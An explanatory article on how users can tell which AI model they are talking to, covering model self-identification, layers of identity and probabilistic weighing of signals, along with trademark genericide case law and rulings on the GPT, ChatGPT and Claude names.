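# Can users tell which AI model they are talking to? Brand names, self-identification and provenance

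## What a name can tell a user about an AI system

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are products that companies build on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Users rarely see the model itself, so they rely on the brand name, the style of the answers and, if they ask, what the assistant says about its own identity to judge which system they are using and how far to trust it.

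A model's reply about its own identity is weak evidence of which model it is. In the early days of GPT-4, a customer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported an example in a forum thread, *Best way to determine what model is is use for response*. The customer's firm had paid for access to GPT-4 and used a short script to check that it was getting the new model. The script's question was "are you gpt-4?" The reply was no, it was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and GPT-4 had not come out yet. The technical record attached to that reply listed the model as gpt-4-0613, a GPT-4 version from June 2023.

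The reply gave the right company but the wrong version, which is possible because "Which model are you?" combines several questions with separate answers.

### The layers of identity

Anthropic's Claude models are a convenient example because the company documents them in some detail. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a published set of instructions for one of these models, states that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, and that Fable has extra safety measures for biology and cybersecurity. Someone who picks Fable 5.2 in the Claude app and asks what is answering could get several different correct answers.

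| Layer | What it is | Correct answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, fixed by training, that compute each answer | The set that Fable 5.2 shares with Mythos 5.2 |
| Version | The maker's name for a release | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Deployment | The weights together with instructions, settings, filters and server | Fable 5.2 with its safeguards, as Anthropic runs it for the app |
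| Product | What the user opens or buys | The Claude app |
| Company | Whoever trained the model, and whoever operates it | Anthropic in both roles |
| Persona | The character, with a name and a manner, that the user talks to | Claude |

Here, "model" means a particular set of weights, not the product around it. Whether a user should care about the model or the product depends on what is at stake.

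Privacy terms depend mostly on the company operating the model. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, Azure OpenAI. Microsoft's help page for the service, *Data and Privacy*, describes them as the same models that OpenAI runs and states that Azure OpenAI does not use customer data to retrain models. A user who correctly identifies the model therefore still does not know whose data terms apply. The model version can also matter. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a default 30-day data retention period specifically for the Fable models.

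Price depends on the version and the deployment. The same product page lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and $40 per million output tokens, and lists a faster mode of the same model at twice those prices.

A model's reliability depends on its settings as well as its weights, and the settings can change while the name stays the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on January 10, 2026, the company cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time at two settings. It also accidentally cut the time at the Extended setting, which people choose for hard questions, and did not fix the mistake until February 4. For more than three weeks, users who picked the same model and setting as before got less reasoning.

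The company responsible for an AI system is not always the one that trained the model. OpenAI trained the models in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, but Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright and similar claims over the models' output. The promise covers only customers who bought the Microsoft product and have put the required safeguards in place.

Users interact with the persona, but it settles none of these four matters. Philosophers have not agreed on what "I" refers to when a model produces it. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) considers several candidates: the architecture with its trained weights, the running process that generated the text, all the copies running at that moment or only the one serving this user, or the weights together with the stored state of one conversation. *The Artificial Self* argues that many such boundaries are coherent.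 Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that people talk to virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes a different account, in which a change of model ends the virtual entity even if the conversation on the screen continues.

When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, it moved existing conversations onto their successors. Whether those users were still talking to the same "someone" depends on which theory one accepts. But the question relevant to reliability is whether they were still using the same weights, and the answer to that is the same under any theory.

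### Where a model's name for itself comes from

A model acquires a name in up to three stages, and at each of them the name reaches it through data that people supply.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model can do this well only by learning to simulate the many characters in those documents, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Text about earlier assistants therefore gives the model possible answers to the question "who are you?" This also explains why GPT-4 could identify itself as GPT-3. As Microsoft points out, GPT-4's training text ended in September 2021 and GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so GPT-3 was the natural answer based on that text alone.

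A model can learn to behave in a certain way from statements about an assistant, without seeing examples of the behavior. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the claim that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although this training had included no examples of German answers. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) applies the same technique to identity, training models on plain statements about what their "I" refers to and then testing them in situations the statements never mention.

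Post-training comes next. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting the weights until the assistant's side reads the way they want. Marks and colleagues describe this as refining one character, "the Assistant", out of the many that the model can already simulate. Developers can also teach the model a name at this stage. The dialogues may come from another model, a practice known as distillation, which companies commonly use to pass a large model's abilities on to a smaller one. If the other model's answers include its name and nobody filters them, the model trained on them may learn that name too.

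The third stage happens when the model is used. A product's operator usually places a block of text, the system prompt, before the conversation, and users do not normally see it. The prompt for Claude Opus 5 contains the sentence "The currently selected version of Claude is Claude Opus 5." According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with such a prompt, but updates to the prompt do not apply to the API, which outside developers use to send requests directly to a model. The same weights can therefore run with or without that sentence in the prompt.

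*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested how much one line of text can affect which model a system says it is, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers first asked each model, through the API, questions such as "Which version of Claude are you?" Both readily answered that they were Claude 2.0. This result is weaker than it looks because the question presupposes that the model is Claude.

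Stronger evidence comes from their main experiment, in which the researchers gave a model two model names and a list of pronouns, some for the self ("I", "me", "mine") and some for others ("they", "them"), and told it to write one of the two names after each word. A score of 1 means the model always paired its true name with the self words, 0 means it always paired the rival's name with them, and 0.5 is chance. When one line in the system prompt correctly identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it scored 0.989 against Claude. When the line falsely identified it as Claude, it scored 0.001. Each score is based on 240 separate queries. The effect on Gemini was weaker. After a line that identified it as GPT, it scored 0.444, near chance, so it no longer favored its true name but did not consistently adopt the false one. These are older models, and a word-pairing task is quite different from a plain question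 about identity, but for GPT-4o, at least, a false line was as effective as a true one.

A model cannot catch the error by inspecting itself. Its weights turn input text into output text, but they are not part of the input. The input includes the name of the weights file or the server's log only if somebody adds it to the conversation. A developer can train or prompt a model with the right name, and Microsoft recommends both methods to customers who want correct replies. A correct reply then repeats what the developer or operator supplied. It is too strong to say of such a model, as Microsoft does of models in general, that asking for its version is like asking for today's weather, where a correct reply would be pure luck. In the GPT-4 case, the technical record was better evidence than the reply because it came from the server that had handled the request.

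### Three signals and a way to weigh them

A user without access to server records has three signals of which model they are talking to. The first is the brand label, the name the operator displays on the app, in a menu of models or beside an answer. The second is self-identification, the model's answer when someone asks for its name, version or maker. The third is the model's style, including its tone, layout, recurring phrases and way of refusing requests.

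Regular users often rely partly on manner to recognize an AI system. *This Is So Claude!* deals with this sort of recognition, and its subtitle refers to recognizing a character "without reidentification". A person can correctly find an answer typical of Claude and still not know which system wrote it. Operators can also change a system's manner without retraining it, as OpenAI did in January 2026 when it edited GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model more conversational. They can also deliberately keep the manner consistent. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* says that moving from quick answers to more effortful ones should not feel like switching to a different model with its own tone.

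To compare such signals it helps to have a measure, and probability theory provides a simple one:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a user gives a hypothesis before seeing the signal, and the posterior odds are the odds they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the signal if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival hypothesis is true. If the ratio is 1, seeing the signal gives the user no reason to change their odds.

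Suppose a shop's website has an unbranded chat assistant, and a customer wonders whether it runs on a fictional model called Alder. Based on knowledge of the market, the customer puts the odds at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. When asked, the assistant says it is Alder. Suppose Alder gives this reply in 90 of 100 such conversations, and the other models the shop might have used give it in 30 of 100 because their developers trained them on Alder's output. Alder is then 3 times as likely as the other models to give this reply, so the odds rise to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. If the other models gave the reply in only 1 of 100 conversations, Alder would be 90 times as likely to give it, and the probability would rise to about 96%. If the shop's system prompt makes any model answer "Alder", the reply is equally likely from all of them and the probability stays at 20%.

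Alder gave its own name 90% of the time in each of the first two versions. The difference came entirely from how often other models give its name, which a user cannot observe within one conversation.

A name's likelihood ratio also depends on whether the user wants to identify the company or the model. The name "ChatGPT" on OpenAI's own app is excellent evidence about the company but poor evidence about which of its models wrote a given answer. A user can multiply the ratios of several signals only if the signals are independent given the true model, and one system prompt can dictate both a name and a manner. If a shop's prompt reads "You are Alder; be warm and brief", a warm, brief reply adds almost no evidence beyond the name.

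### Four ways a signal can fail

Both a model's self-identification and the label on its answers can be false. The GPT-4 that answered "GPT-3" is a case of identity mismatch, in which a model names a different model or maker from the real one. Some current models do this often, while others almost never do. In the forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, from August and September 2026, ChatGPT users complained that answers labeled GPT-5.6 Sol had really come from a smaller model, and one cited a data field that read gpt-5.5-mini. OpenAI's team replied that account activity can temporarily limit access to certain models even on a paid plan, but did not address the label, so the complaint rests on the users' own observations.

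A name such as ChatGPT can be accurate without showing which model wrote an answer. From March 2026, when paying users reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, as a fallback and left it out of the model menu. Operators can avoid this by telling users when the model changes. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that when a safety filter in the Claude apps blocks a request to Fable and an Opus model answers instead, the user gets a notice and the answer carries the name of the model that wrote it. System prompts, which can supply a model's name, are harder for users to see. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publish the system prompts of its chat products. Anthropic publishes only one version for each current model, which it uses in some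 chats with web search turned off.

Users can't identify a system by its manner when too many systems share that manner. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who examined the internal activity of several models and found the Assistant character close to helpful, professional human types. If developers at different companies all aim for that kind of character, their assistants will tend to sound alike, and a polite, well-organized answer will be about as likely to come from one as from another.

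The remaining failure arises outside any AI system, in how the public uses brand names. People may start to call any chatbot "ChatGPT". Lawyers call it genericide when a brand name becomes the ordinary word for a whole class of products and its owner loses the trademark. The other three failures can happen without genericide, because customers may not know which of a company's models they are talking to even if the company owns a name that everyone associates with it alone.

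## How a brand name stops identifying its maker

A trademark is a word or symbol that distinguishes one seller's products from another's. It is useful because buyers cannot inspect everything they buy. Someone who liked a brand of coffee last month can buy it again without reading about the beans. William Landes, an economist, and Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, made this saving the center of their theory in *Trademark Law: An Economic Perspective* (1987). They counted the full price of a product as the money paid plus the cost of finding out what the product is like, which a trademark reduces.

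The saving depends on the product staying much the same from one purchase to the next, and Landes and Posner argued that trademarks also give firms a reason to keep it the same. A firm that has spent heavily on a name wastes that money if a bad batch drives buyers away, while a firm selling under a name that anyone can use has much less to lose. However, this incentive weakens when buyers are less able to notice a bad batch. Coffee drinkers notice stale coffee at once, but few ChatGPT users could have measured OpenAI's accidental cut in reasoning time in early 2026.

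A trademark indicates that everything sold under the name comes from a single source, but buyers need not know what that source is. In one survey of women who knew about non-stick coatings, only 9.1% could name DuPont as the manufacturer of Teflon. The federal district court for eastern New York held in *E. I. DuPont De Nemours & Co. v. Yoshida International, Inc.* (1975) that this did not weaken the trademark. DuPont made the coating but not the pans. It let cookware companies display a Teflon seal if they applied the coating to its standards, so the seal was DuPont's assurance about one component of another company's product.

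### The legal test for a generic name

Under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute of 1946, the US test for genericide is "the primary significance of the registered mark to the relevant public". In *Elliott v. Google* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described this as a choice between "who are you?" and "what are you?" A trademark survives if people mainly understand it as identifying who a product comes from, and is generic if they mainly understand it as the name of the product itself. Aspirin, cellophane and escalator were all once trademarks that became generic in the US.

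The word "primary" matters because a name can identify both a kind of product and its maker. Someone who asks for "a Kleenex" is naming a kind of product and may also want that particular brand. A name can also be generic for one product and a valid trademark for another. "Ivory" is a good trademark for soap, but no company could own it as a name for things made from elephant tusks.

In *United States Patent and Trademark Office v. Booking.com* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court gave a quick way to check whether a name is generic. If "Booking.com" were generic, people would think of its competitor Travelocity as "a Booking.com", and a traveler might ask a friend for her favorite "Booking.com" provider. The lower courts had found that consumers do not understand the name this way, and the trademark office no longer disputed that finding. The Court therefore rejected the office's argument that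 a generic word plus ".com" is nearly always generic.

US law treats genericide as a form of abandonment, as Loeb & Loeb's *Death by popular demand* (2018) explains, but an owner can lose a name even while fighting to keep it. In the aspirin case of 1921, Judge Learned Hand held that the only question was what buyers understood by the word. If they took it to mean only a kind of drug, the manufacturer's efforts to teach them otherwise made no difference.

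### How "thermos" became an ordinary word

The best-documented example is *American Thermos Prod. Co. v. Aladdin Industries, Inc.*, a 1962 decision by a federal district court in Connecticut. The American Thermos Bottle Company started selling vacuum flasks in 1907. For the next sixteen years it advertised them as "Thermos bottles" and hardly ever used a plain description such as "vacuum bottle". It boasted in its 1910 catalogue that Thermos was a household word. In 1917 it told dealers that the public's use of the word was free advertising worth three to four million dollars.

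In 1922 a court in Massachusetts hinted that the word "thermos" might already be descriptive. The company then began adding "vacuum bottle" to its advertisements, but over the next thirty years it sent at most about three dozen letters protesting the way newspapers, novels and dictionaries used the word. It was afraid of losing the name but wanted to keep the free advertising. By the time it took the problem seriously, sending 1,171 protest letters in 1961 alone, the word had become part of everyday English.

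The lawsuit began in 1958, after a competitor, Aladdin, announced plans to sell "thermos bottles". Each company commissioned a survey, and the questions in the two surveys were very different.

Aladdin's researchers interviewed 3,300 people. They first asked whether people knew of containers that keep drinks hot or cold, and whether they had used one. Next they asked what people would say to a store clerk to buy one, how they would describe one to a friend, and what they called the ones they had at home. They asked for manufacturers and brand names last, so the earlier questions did not prompt people to think of a brand. The interviewers did not know who had commissioned the survey or that it was for a lawsuit. About 75% of adults who knew of such containers called one a "thermos", and about 11% said "vacuum bottle". About 12% of adults knew that Thermos was a trademark.

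Researchers for American Thermos asked 3,650 people to name any trademarks or brand names they knew for vacuum flasks. About a third answered "Thermos". This question was much less informative because it asked for a brand. Someone who called every vacuum flask a "thermos" could easily give the same answer as someone who used the word only for one company's flasks.

The judge ruled that the word had become generic, and said that the other evidence, including hundreds of clippings from books, newspapers and magazines, would have been enough without either survey. Kemp Malone, a language scholar, testified that people tend to adopt the shortest and simplest word that conveys their meaning. "Vacuum bottle" was available throughout, but the judge thought it sounded too much like laboratory equipment to catch on.

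If people are equally likely to call a vacuum flask a "thermos" no matter who made it, the word provides no evidence about the maker (its likelihood ratio is 1).

Some buyers still relied on the brand, however, and the judge wanted to protect them. He let Aladdin use the word only in lower case and only after its own name, as in "Aladdin's thermos". He also barred Aladdin from calling its flasks "genuine" or "original". American Thermos kept its exclusive right to the capitalized forms.

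### The Teflon survey, step by step

In the Teflon case, DuPont sued the Japanese company YKK for trademark infringement for selling a nylon zipper called Eflon. YKK argued in part that "Teflon" had become generic, and it had survey results much like those in the Thermos case. Among women who knew of non-stick pans, 86.1% gave only "Teflon" or "Teflon II" when interviewers asked for the pans' "name or names", and 71.7% gave only those names when asked what they would say to a store clerk or a friend.

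DuPont responded with a telephone survey that asked almost the same thing but used the words "brand name or trademark". Of the people who said they knew one, 80% answered "Teflon". The judge concluded that people in all these surveys were only supplying a name, and that their answers did not show whether they understood it mainly as a kind of coating or as a particular company's coating.

A second DuPont survey put that question directly. Researchers can repeat its method with any name:

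1. Explain the difference between a brand name and a common name, using an undisputed example. DuPont's interviewers used "Chevrolet" and "automobile".
2. Read out a list of names that includes the disputed one. DuPont's list had eight.
3. Ask whether each is a brand name or a common name.
4. Check the answers for the undisputed names. If most people sort these correctly, they have understood the task.
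5. Compare the result for the disputed name with the results for the others.

In DuPont's survey, 68% of people called Teflon a brand name and 31% called it a common name. The judge found that people were good at telling the two kinds of name apart, and he rejected YKK's claim that Teflon was generic. He also noted that DuPont had consistently policed the name. The company had lost its trademark on "cellophane" in 1936, and it tried to make sure "Teflon" always appeared with a plain description such as "non-stick finish".

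Google and Booking.com later used surveys of the same kind to defend their own names.

| Name | Share of people who called it a brand name |
|---|---|
| Google | Just over 93% |
| Booking.com | 74.8% |
| Teflon | 68% |
| Washingmachine.com | 33% |

The Booking.com survey included Washingmachine.com as a comparison. It did not correspond to any company, but a third of people still took it for a brand. They may have assumed that any name ending in ".com" belongs to a particular business, because only one owner can hold a web address at a time. This result gives a rough idea of how many people will say "brand" because of a name's form alone, so a score of 33% for a real brand of that form would be no evidence that people recognized it.

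Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in the Supreme Court case, thought the comparison undermined the whole survey. "Booking.com" and "Washingmachine.com" are equally descriptive, so he attributed the difference in their scores to advertising. A company could probably achieve a similar score for Washingmachine.com by spending enough on advertising, but the name would be just as generic as before. Justice Sonia Sotomayor voted with the majority but agreed that surveys can be unreliable evidence on this question.

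Breyer's objection is strong when the issue is whether one company should control ordinary words that its competitors need. It is weaker for an invented word like Teflon, which nobody needed before DuPont coined it. It also matters less to someone who only wants to know what buyers can infer from a name. If most people have learned from advertising that a name belongs to one company, the name carries information about a product's source, whatever its legal status.

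A researcher could run the same survey on the names of AI products. The list might include several assistants, common terms such as "chatbot" and "search engine", and an invented name that resembles the real ones. A high score would show that people believe a name belongs to one company, but not that they know which company, let alone which model they are using. Most people in DuPont's survey knew that Teflon was a brand, but very few in YKK's survey could say whose brand it was.

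### Why "googling" did not make Google generic

The Ninth Circuit ruled in the Google case that using a brand as a verb does not prove it has become generic, though people often assume it does. In 2012 Chris Gillespie registered 763 web addresses containing the word "google", including googledisney.com. Google complained to an arbitration body, which transferred the addresses to Google. Gillespie and David Elliott then asked a court to cancel the Google trademark, arguing that most people use "google" as a verb meaning to search the internet.

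The court found two problems with this argument. First, a claim of genericness has to be about a type of product or service. The relevant product was the search engine, but Elliott and Gillespie's evidence was about the act of searching. Second, a person can use a verb with a particular brand in mind, which the trial judge had called a "discriminate" use. The same sentence, "I googled it," is discriminate when the speaker means that they used Google and indiscriminate when they don't care which search engine they used.

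The main survey for Elliott and Gillespie had the same weakness. More than half of the 251 respondents used "google" as a verb when asked what word or phrase they would use to tell a friend to search for something on the internet. Their answers did not show whether they meant Google's search engine or any search engine.

Both courts assumed for the sake of argument that most people use the verb "google" for searching with any search engine. Elliott and Gillespie still lost because they had no good evidence that people used the word as a name for search engines in general. No competitor called its product "a google", and in Google's own survey more than nine in ten people said that Google was a brand name. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2017.

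Judge Paul Watford agreed with the result but did not want to rule out evidence of verb use in future cases. He pointed out that how people use a word as a verb is often related to how they use it as a noun. The trial judge had excluded some of Elliott's evidence because he submitted it too late. That evidence suggested that some people said they had "googled" a website when they had reached it through a different search engine. Comparing what people say they used with what they actually used is more informative than studying the verb alone, and researchers could make the same comparison for AI assistants.

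### What language data adds

A survey records what people think a word means at one moment, but brand names usually change meaning gradually. *Going Generic* (Heilpern, Brown and colleagues, 2024) attributes genericide to linguistic drift, the ordinary process by which words change meaning over time. It recommends studying genericide with a corpus, a large searchable collection of real texts that shows how often people use a word and in what contexts. The paper applies this method to "escalator" and "trampoline", two trademarks that courts have declared generic.

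Courts already use some evidence about language, mainly dictionaries and examples from the media. *Reclaiming the Primary Significance Test* argues that neither is as objective as courts have assumed. In the Thermos case, for example, most of the dictionaries in evidence gave both meanings of the word, so each side could cite them.

Software can measure usage on a much larger scale. Shackell (2022), in *Proving and Preventing Genericide with AI*, describes three measurements that he and a colleague developed using a language model trained on 100 billion words:

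- **Capitalization.** They count how often people write a name with a capital letter. If nearly everyone writes "aspirin" and hardly anyone writes "Aspirin", the word is probably generic.
- **Shared contexts.** They check whether the capitalized and lower-case forms appear near the same words. If they do, most writers probably do not distinguish between them.
- **Range of contexts.** They measure how varied a word's surroundings are. Names of categories tend to appear in more varied contexts than names of things within the category, as "dog" does compared with "dachshund". A brand name that appears in an unusually wide range of contexts may have become the name of a category.

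The three measurements sorted 30 example trademarks into generic, somewhat generic and distinctive, with a couple of anomalies. The test was small, but the approach has advantages over interviews. Online text is usually dated, so researchers can follow a word from month to month, and the results don't depend on how an interviewer phrased a question. Shackell also argues that genericness is a matter of degree and that economic harm can begin long before a court cancels a trademark.

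The main weakness of a corpus is that it shows what people wrote but not what they had in mind. Elliott and Gillespie pointed to an email in which Google's cofounder Larry Page told readers to "keep googling", with a lowercase "g". The Ninth Circuit refused to infer anything from the missing capital, and Page presumably had his own search engine in mind. Companies could also try to influence the data by planting sentences such as "My Samsung is the best iPhone I've ever owned", although Shackell thinks online communities would notice and object. A corpus is therefore most useful for showing when and how fast usage changed, while a Teflon survey is better for showing what people now take the word to mean.

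### Do generic names confuse buyers?

Courts seldom find that a famous brand name has become generic ("genericide"), partly because the rules favor the owner. A registered trademark is valid unless a challenger proves otherwise, and the court in the Teflon case thought doubts should be resolved in the owner's favor. Courts can also disagree about the same word. The Exchequer Court of Canada (1969) found that "thermos" was a common description of vacuum bottles in Canada but still identified one company's bottles, so the trademark could stay on the register.

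Loose usage may do little harm. The legal scholar Laura Heymann points out that people in the southern United States use "coke" for any soda and still get the drinks they want. People "xerox" documents without forgetting that Xerox is a brand. Linford argues more broadly in *A Linguistic Justification for Protecting “Generic” Trademarks* that trademark law does not reflect what linguists know about how words gain and lose meanings.

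A court's decision is a poor measure of how much a name tells people. A trademark can survive even though many people misunderstand it, as Teflon did when 31% of people thought it was a common name. But Heymann's soda drinkers avoid confusion because they have other information. A waiter in Georgia can ask "What kind?", and a can has a label. The judge in the Thermos case also relied on other information when he required Aladdin to put its own name before "thermos".

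When that other information is missing, buyers can end up with something they did not specifically choose. In the Thermos case, most customers used "thermos" for any vacuum flask, but shops treated it strictly as a brand. A customer who asked for "a thermos" and would have been happy with any make was almost always offered the one from American Thermos, so Aladdin lost sales.

### Genericide and passing off

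Genericide, in which a brand name loses its original meaning among the public, is a poor model for what happens when an AI system gives the wrong name for itself. The system can mislead someone without any change in how people use the name, which genericide requires.

An assistant that runs on another company's model might tell a user that it is Claude. A user who knows that Anthropic makes Claude would then wrongly conclude that Anthropic made the model. The reply is misleading because the name still identifies one company. If "Claude" had become an ordinary word for any chatbot, the reply would be true but would not identify the maker.

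This is closer to what lawyers call passing off, which means presenting one seller's goods as another's. The Ninth Circuit discussed an example in the Google case. In *Coca-Cola v. Overland* (1982), Coca-Cola sued a restaurant whose servers regularly gave customers a different cola when they ordered "a coke", without telling them. The restaurant argued that "coke" had become a generic word for cola, and its employees said they believed customers meant it that way. The court rejected this evidence because the employees had no personal knowledge of what customers were thinking. Coca-Cola has also sent employees undercover to catch retailers making this switch, according to *Deliberate?*, a post on a Loyola University Chicago law school blog.

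The restaurant's defense connects the two problems, because if the word really had become generic, a customer who ordered "a coke" and got another cola would have received what they asked for. The switch deceived customers only to the extent that they still expected Coca-Cola.

The comparison with passing off also has limits. The restaurant's staff knew which drink they were serving, but a model that gives another model's name may be repeating something from its training data that no one intended it to learn. But a lack of intent does not necessarily excuse a company under trademark law. DuPont won its infringement claim against YKK because confusion was likely, even though the judge found no evidence of bad faith or that any buyer had actually been confused.

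A model sometimes falsely identifies itself as another model from the same company, as when GPT-4 called itself GPT-3. A trademark such as Teflon or Coke identifies a product's source, so even a trademark that had not become generic would not have corrected this mistake.

A company worried about genericide can write to newspapers and dictionaries, put a plain description after its brand name, and survey the public to see whether the name still identifies its maker. None of this would stop another company's model from giving that name when a user asks what it is. Preventing that requires changing the model's training or system prompt, which the brand's owner usually doesn't control.

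## ChatGPT, GPT and Claude as brand names

Between 2024 and 2026, authorities in the US, the European Union, Britain and Singapore ruled on whether "GPT" and "ChatGPT" identify OpenAI. Most of these rulings depend on the difference between generic and descriptive names. No company can own a generic name. A descriptive name tells buyers about a feature of the product, and a company can own it once the public treats it as a brand. Lawyers call this acquired distinctiveness. Gerben Law's *“GPT” Too Generic for Trademark Protection, Says USPTO* gives the example of American Airlines, which describes an airline in America but which people recognize as the name of one company.

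### GPT

GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", a type of language model. OpenAI introduced the first one in 2018 and numbered its successors, as Gambino and Westbrook explain in *What Is ‘GPT’ And Who Owns It?* The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) let the company register GPT-3 and GPT-4, but in February 2024 it refused to register "GPT" alone.

*U.S. Patent Office Rejects OpenAI Bid to Trademark ‘GPT’* quotes the examiner's reasoning that software companies were widely using "GPT" for programs that answer questions based on pre-trained data. OpenAI had argued that consumers do not know what the letters stand for, but the examiner thought this made no difference if buyers were used to seeing "GPT" as the label for a type of software. Many people, for example, know what a DVD is without knowing what the abbreviation stands for. The examiner also warned that the term "appears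 to be generic", though this was not yet a formal finding.

OpenAI submitted a consumer survey, but the trademark office refused it again on May 12, 2025. According to Gerben Law, the office backed this refusal with more than 100 pages of evidence and called the term "likely generic". That ruled out OpenAI's fallback argument that "GPT" had acquired distinctiveness, because a generic term cannot do so however famous its owner becomes. OpenAI also argued that nobody had used "GPT" before it launched ChatGPT. The office replied that it had to judge a term by how people use it now, and that language changes quickly in the software business.

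Marks IP Law's *CHATGPT Merely Descriptive of Chatbot Software* reproduces an official description of the survey, which used the Teflon method. An expert named Neal had 213 software developers sort a list of terms that included "GPT". OpenAI argued that the results tied the term to its brand. The office objected to the choice of respondents because OpenAI's customers include the general public, and a small group of developers cannot represent them.

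The objection is sound, but the survey could have been off in either direction. Developers are more likely than other people to know "GPT" as a technical term, which would lower its score as a brand. They are also more likely to know the names of OpenAI's models, which would raise it. Only a survey of ordinary users could show which effect is larger.

The European Union's trademark office, the EUIPO, went further on October 17, 2025, and invalidated OpenAI's existing registrations for GPT, GPT-3 and GPT-4, along with most of the one for GPT-5, according to DDG's *EUIPO Invalidates OpenAI’s “GPT”, “GPT-3”, “GPT-4” and “GPT-5” Trademarks* (2025). The GPT-5 registration survived only for goods unrelated to language models, such as headphones and diving equipment. The office considered mainly English-speaking professionals and specialist users, who it thought would read the 3, 4 and 5 as version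 numbers.

OpenAI failed to overturn the EU decision that "GPT" describes a technology, as Preiss reported in *OpenAI’s European GPT trademark setback tests ownership of AI terminology* (2026). The case was due to return to the EUIPO's Cancellation Division, which would examine whether consumers have come to see "GPT" as an OpenAI brand.

In Britain, by contrast, OpenAI holds a registration for GPT. In 2026 the Intellectual Property Office (UK IPO, 2026) refused to let another company register "CallGPT". The hearing officer found that average consumers were unlikely to give the letters GPT any meaning. This finding largely reflects a lack of evidence. The applicants had no lawyer and relied mainly on a list of web links, some to Wikipedia, to prove that "GPT" was a common technical term. The officer had no evidence of whether ordinary British consumers knew the term.

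On October 28, 2026, Singapore's trademark office, IPOS, ruled in a dispute over "GemGPT", a name for gemstone authentication and AI software. EconoTimes' *Singapore Ruling Lets Porolis Advance GemGPT Trademark Application* (2026) reports that IPOS accepted that ChatGPT was well known in Singapore by May 2023, when the applicant filed. But OpenAI had not shown that consumers took "GPT" by itself to mean OpenAI, so the application could go ahead. Better evidence might still prove that consumers made this link at a later date.

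Of the three names, GPT is the closest to a generic term. It began as a technical description that OpenAI later tried to turn into a brand, whereas "thermos" was a brand from the start. OpenAI has also used GPT as a common noun, as when it started calling customized versions of ChatGPT "GPTs" in November 2023. Specialists use "GPT" to describe a technology. The authorities disagree about whether it means anything to everyone else, but either way the letters are not good evidence that a product comes from OpenAI.

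### ChatGPT

OpenAI applied to register CHATGPT in the US in December 2022, within a month of the product's launch. An examiner found the name descriptive and refused to register it, and OpenAI appealed to the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board. The TTABlog's *CHATGPT Not Inherently Distinctive, but USPTO Accepted Claim of Acquired Distinctiveness* (2026) summarizes the Board's ruling of March 4, 2026.

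The Board took the name apart and put it back together:

1. "Chat" describes what the software does, which is to hold conversations.
2. "GPT" describes the technology inside it. Many of OpenAI's customers are sophisticated users who know the term, and it also appears in mainstream dictionaries and newspapers.
3. The combination means nothing more than its parts, a chatbot that uses a generative pre-trained transformer.

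The second step is the weakest. The law firm Sterne Kessler suggested that the Board may have overestimated how many consumers understand "GPT". A dictionary entry shows that a term is in use, but not that most people could explain it. The step is also somewhat inconsistent with the refusal of GPT a year earlier, when OpenAI's survey failed because it covered only developers. This time, the Board relied partly on what developers know.

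OpenAI also argued that its competitors did not need the letters "GPT", since they had chosen names such as Perplexity, Copilot, Bard and Claude. According to the law firm CLL, the Board replied that a name can be descriptive whether or not competitors need it, and that some other companies did use "GPT" in their brands.

OpenAI lost the appeal but can still get its trademark. In August 2024 it had also claimed that, even if the name was descriptive, the public had come to recognize ChatGPT as its brand. Applicants usually make this claim after five years of use, and OpenAI had less than two. But it could point to more than a million users in the first five days, more than 100 million active users within two months, extensive press coverage and deliberate copying by others. The examiner accepted the claim, so the Board didn't have to rule on it, and the application went forward on that basis.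 According to GleanMark's *OpenAI OpCo, LLC (P) vs BYZANTINE CHAIN LTD (D)*, a page of trademark records, the applications for ChatGPT and GPT were both still pending in spring 2026.

A ruling that a name is descriptive is weak evidence of what people think when they hear it. In the clearest example, the EU General Court upheld the refusal to register OPENAI for software because the public could understand it as "accessible or unrestricted artificial intelligence" (*Judgment of the General Court (Eighth Chamber)*, 2026). Under EU law, one descriptive meaning is enough for a refusal, even if the name has several others. The EUIPO still has to examine the separate question of whether people in fact associate "OpenAI" with the company.

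Names that are not very distinctive are common in the AI industry. GleanMark's *An EU Court Just Told OpenAI It Can't Own Its Own Name* (2026) counted registered US trademarks that were filed from 2015 to 2025. Of those containing the word "AI", 16.5% were on the Supplemental Register, a second-tier list for names not distinctive enough for the main one, compared with 3.3% of all trademarks.

### Do people call any chatbot "ChatGPT"?

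The evidence that OpenAI gave the trademark offices shows how well known ChatGPT is, but it doesn't show whether people treat the name as a brand or as a generic word. In Britain, for example, the company showed that people had opened more than 1.35 million ChatGPT accounts by Christmas 2022 and another 3.3 million by the end of February 2023. A famous name can remain a trademark, as Google has, or become generic, as Thermos did in the United States.

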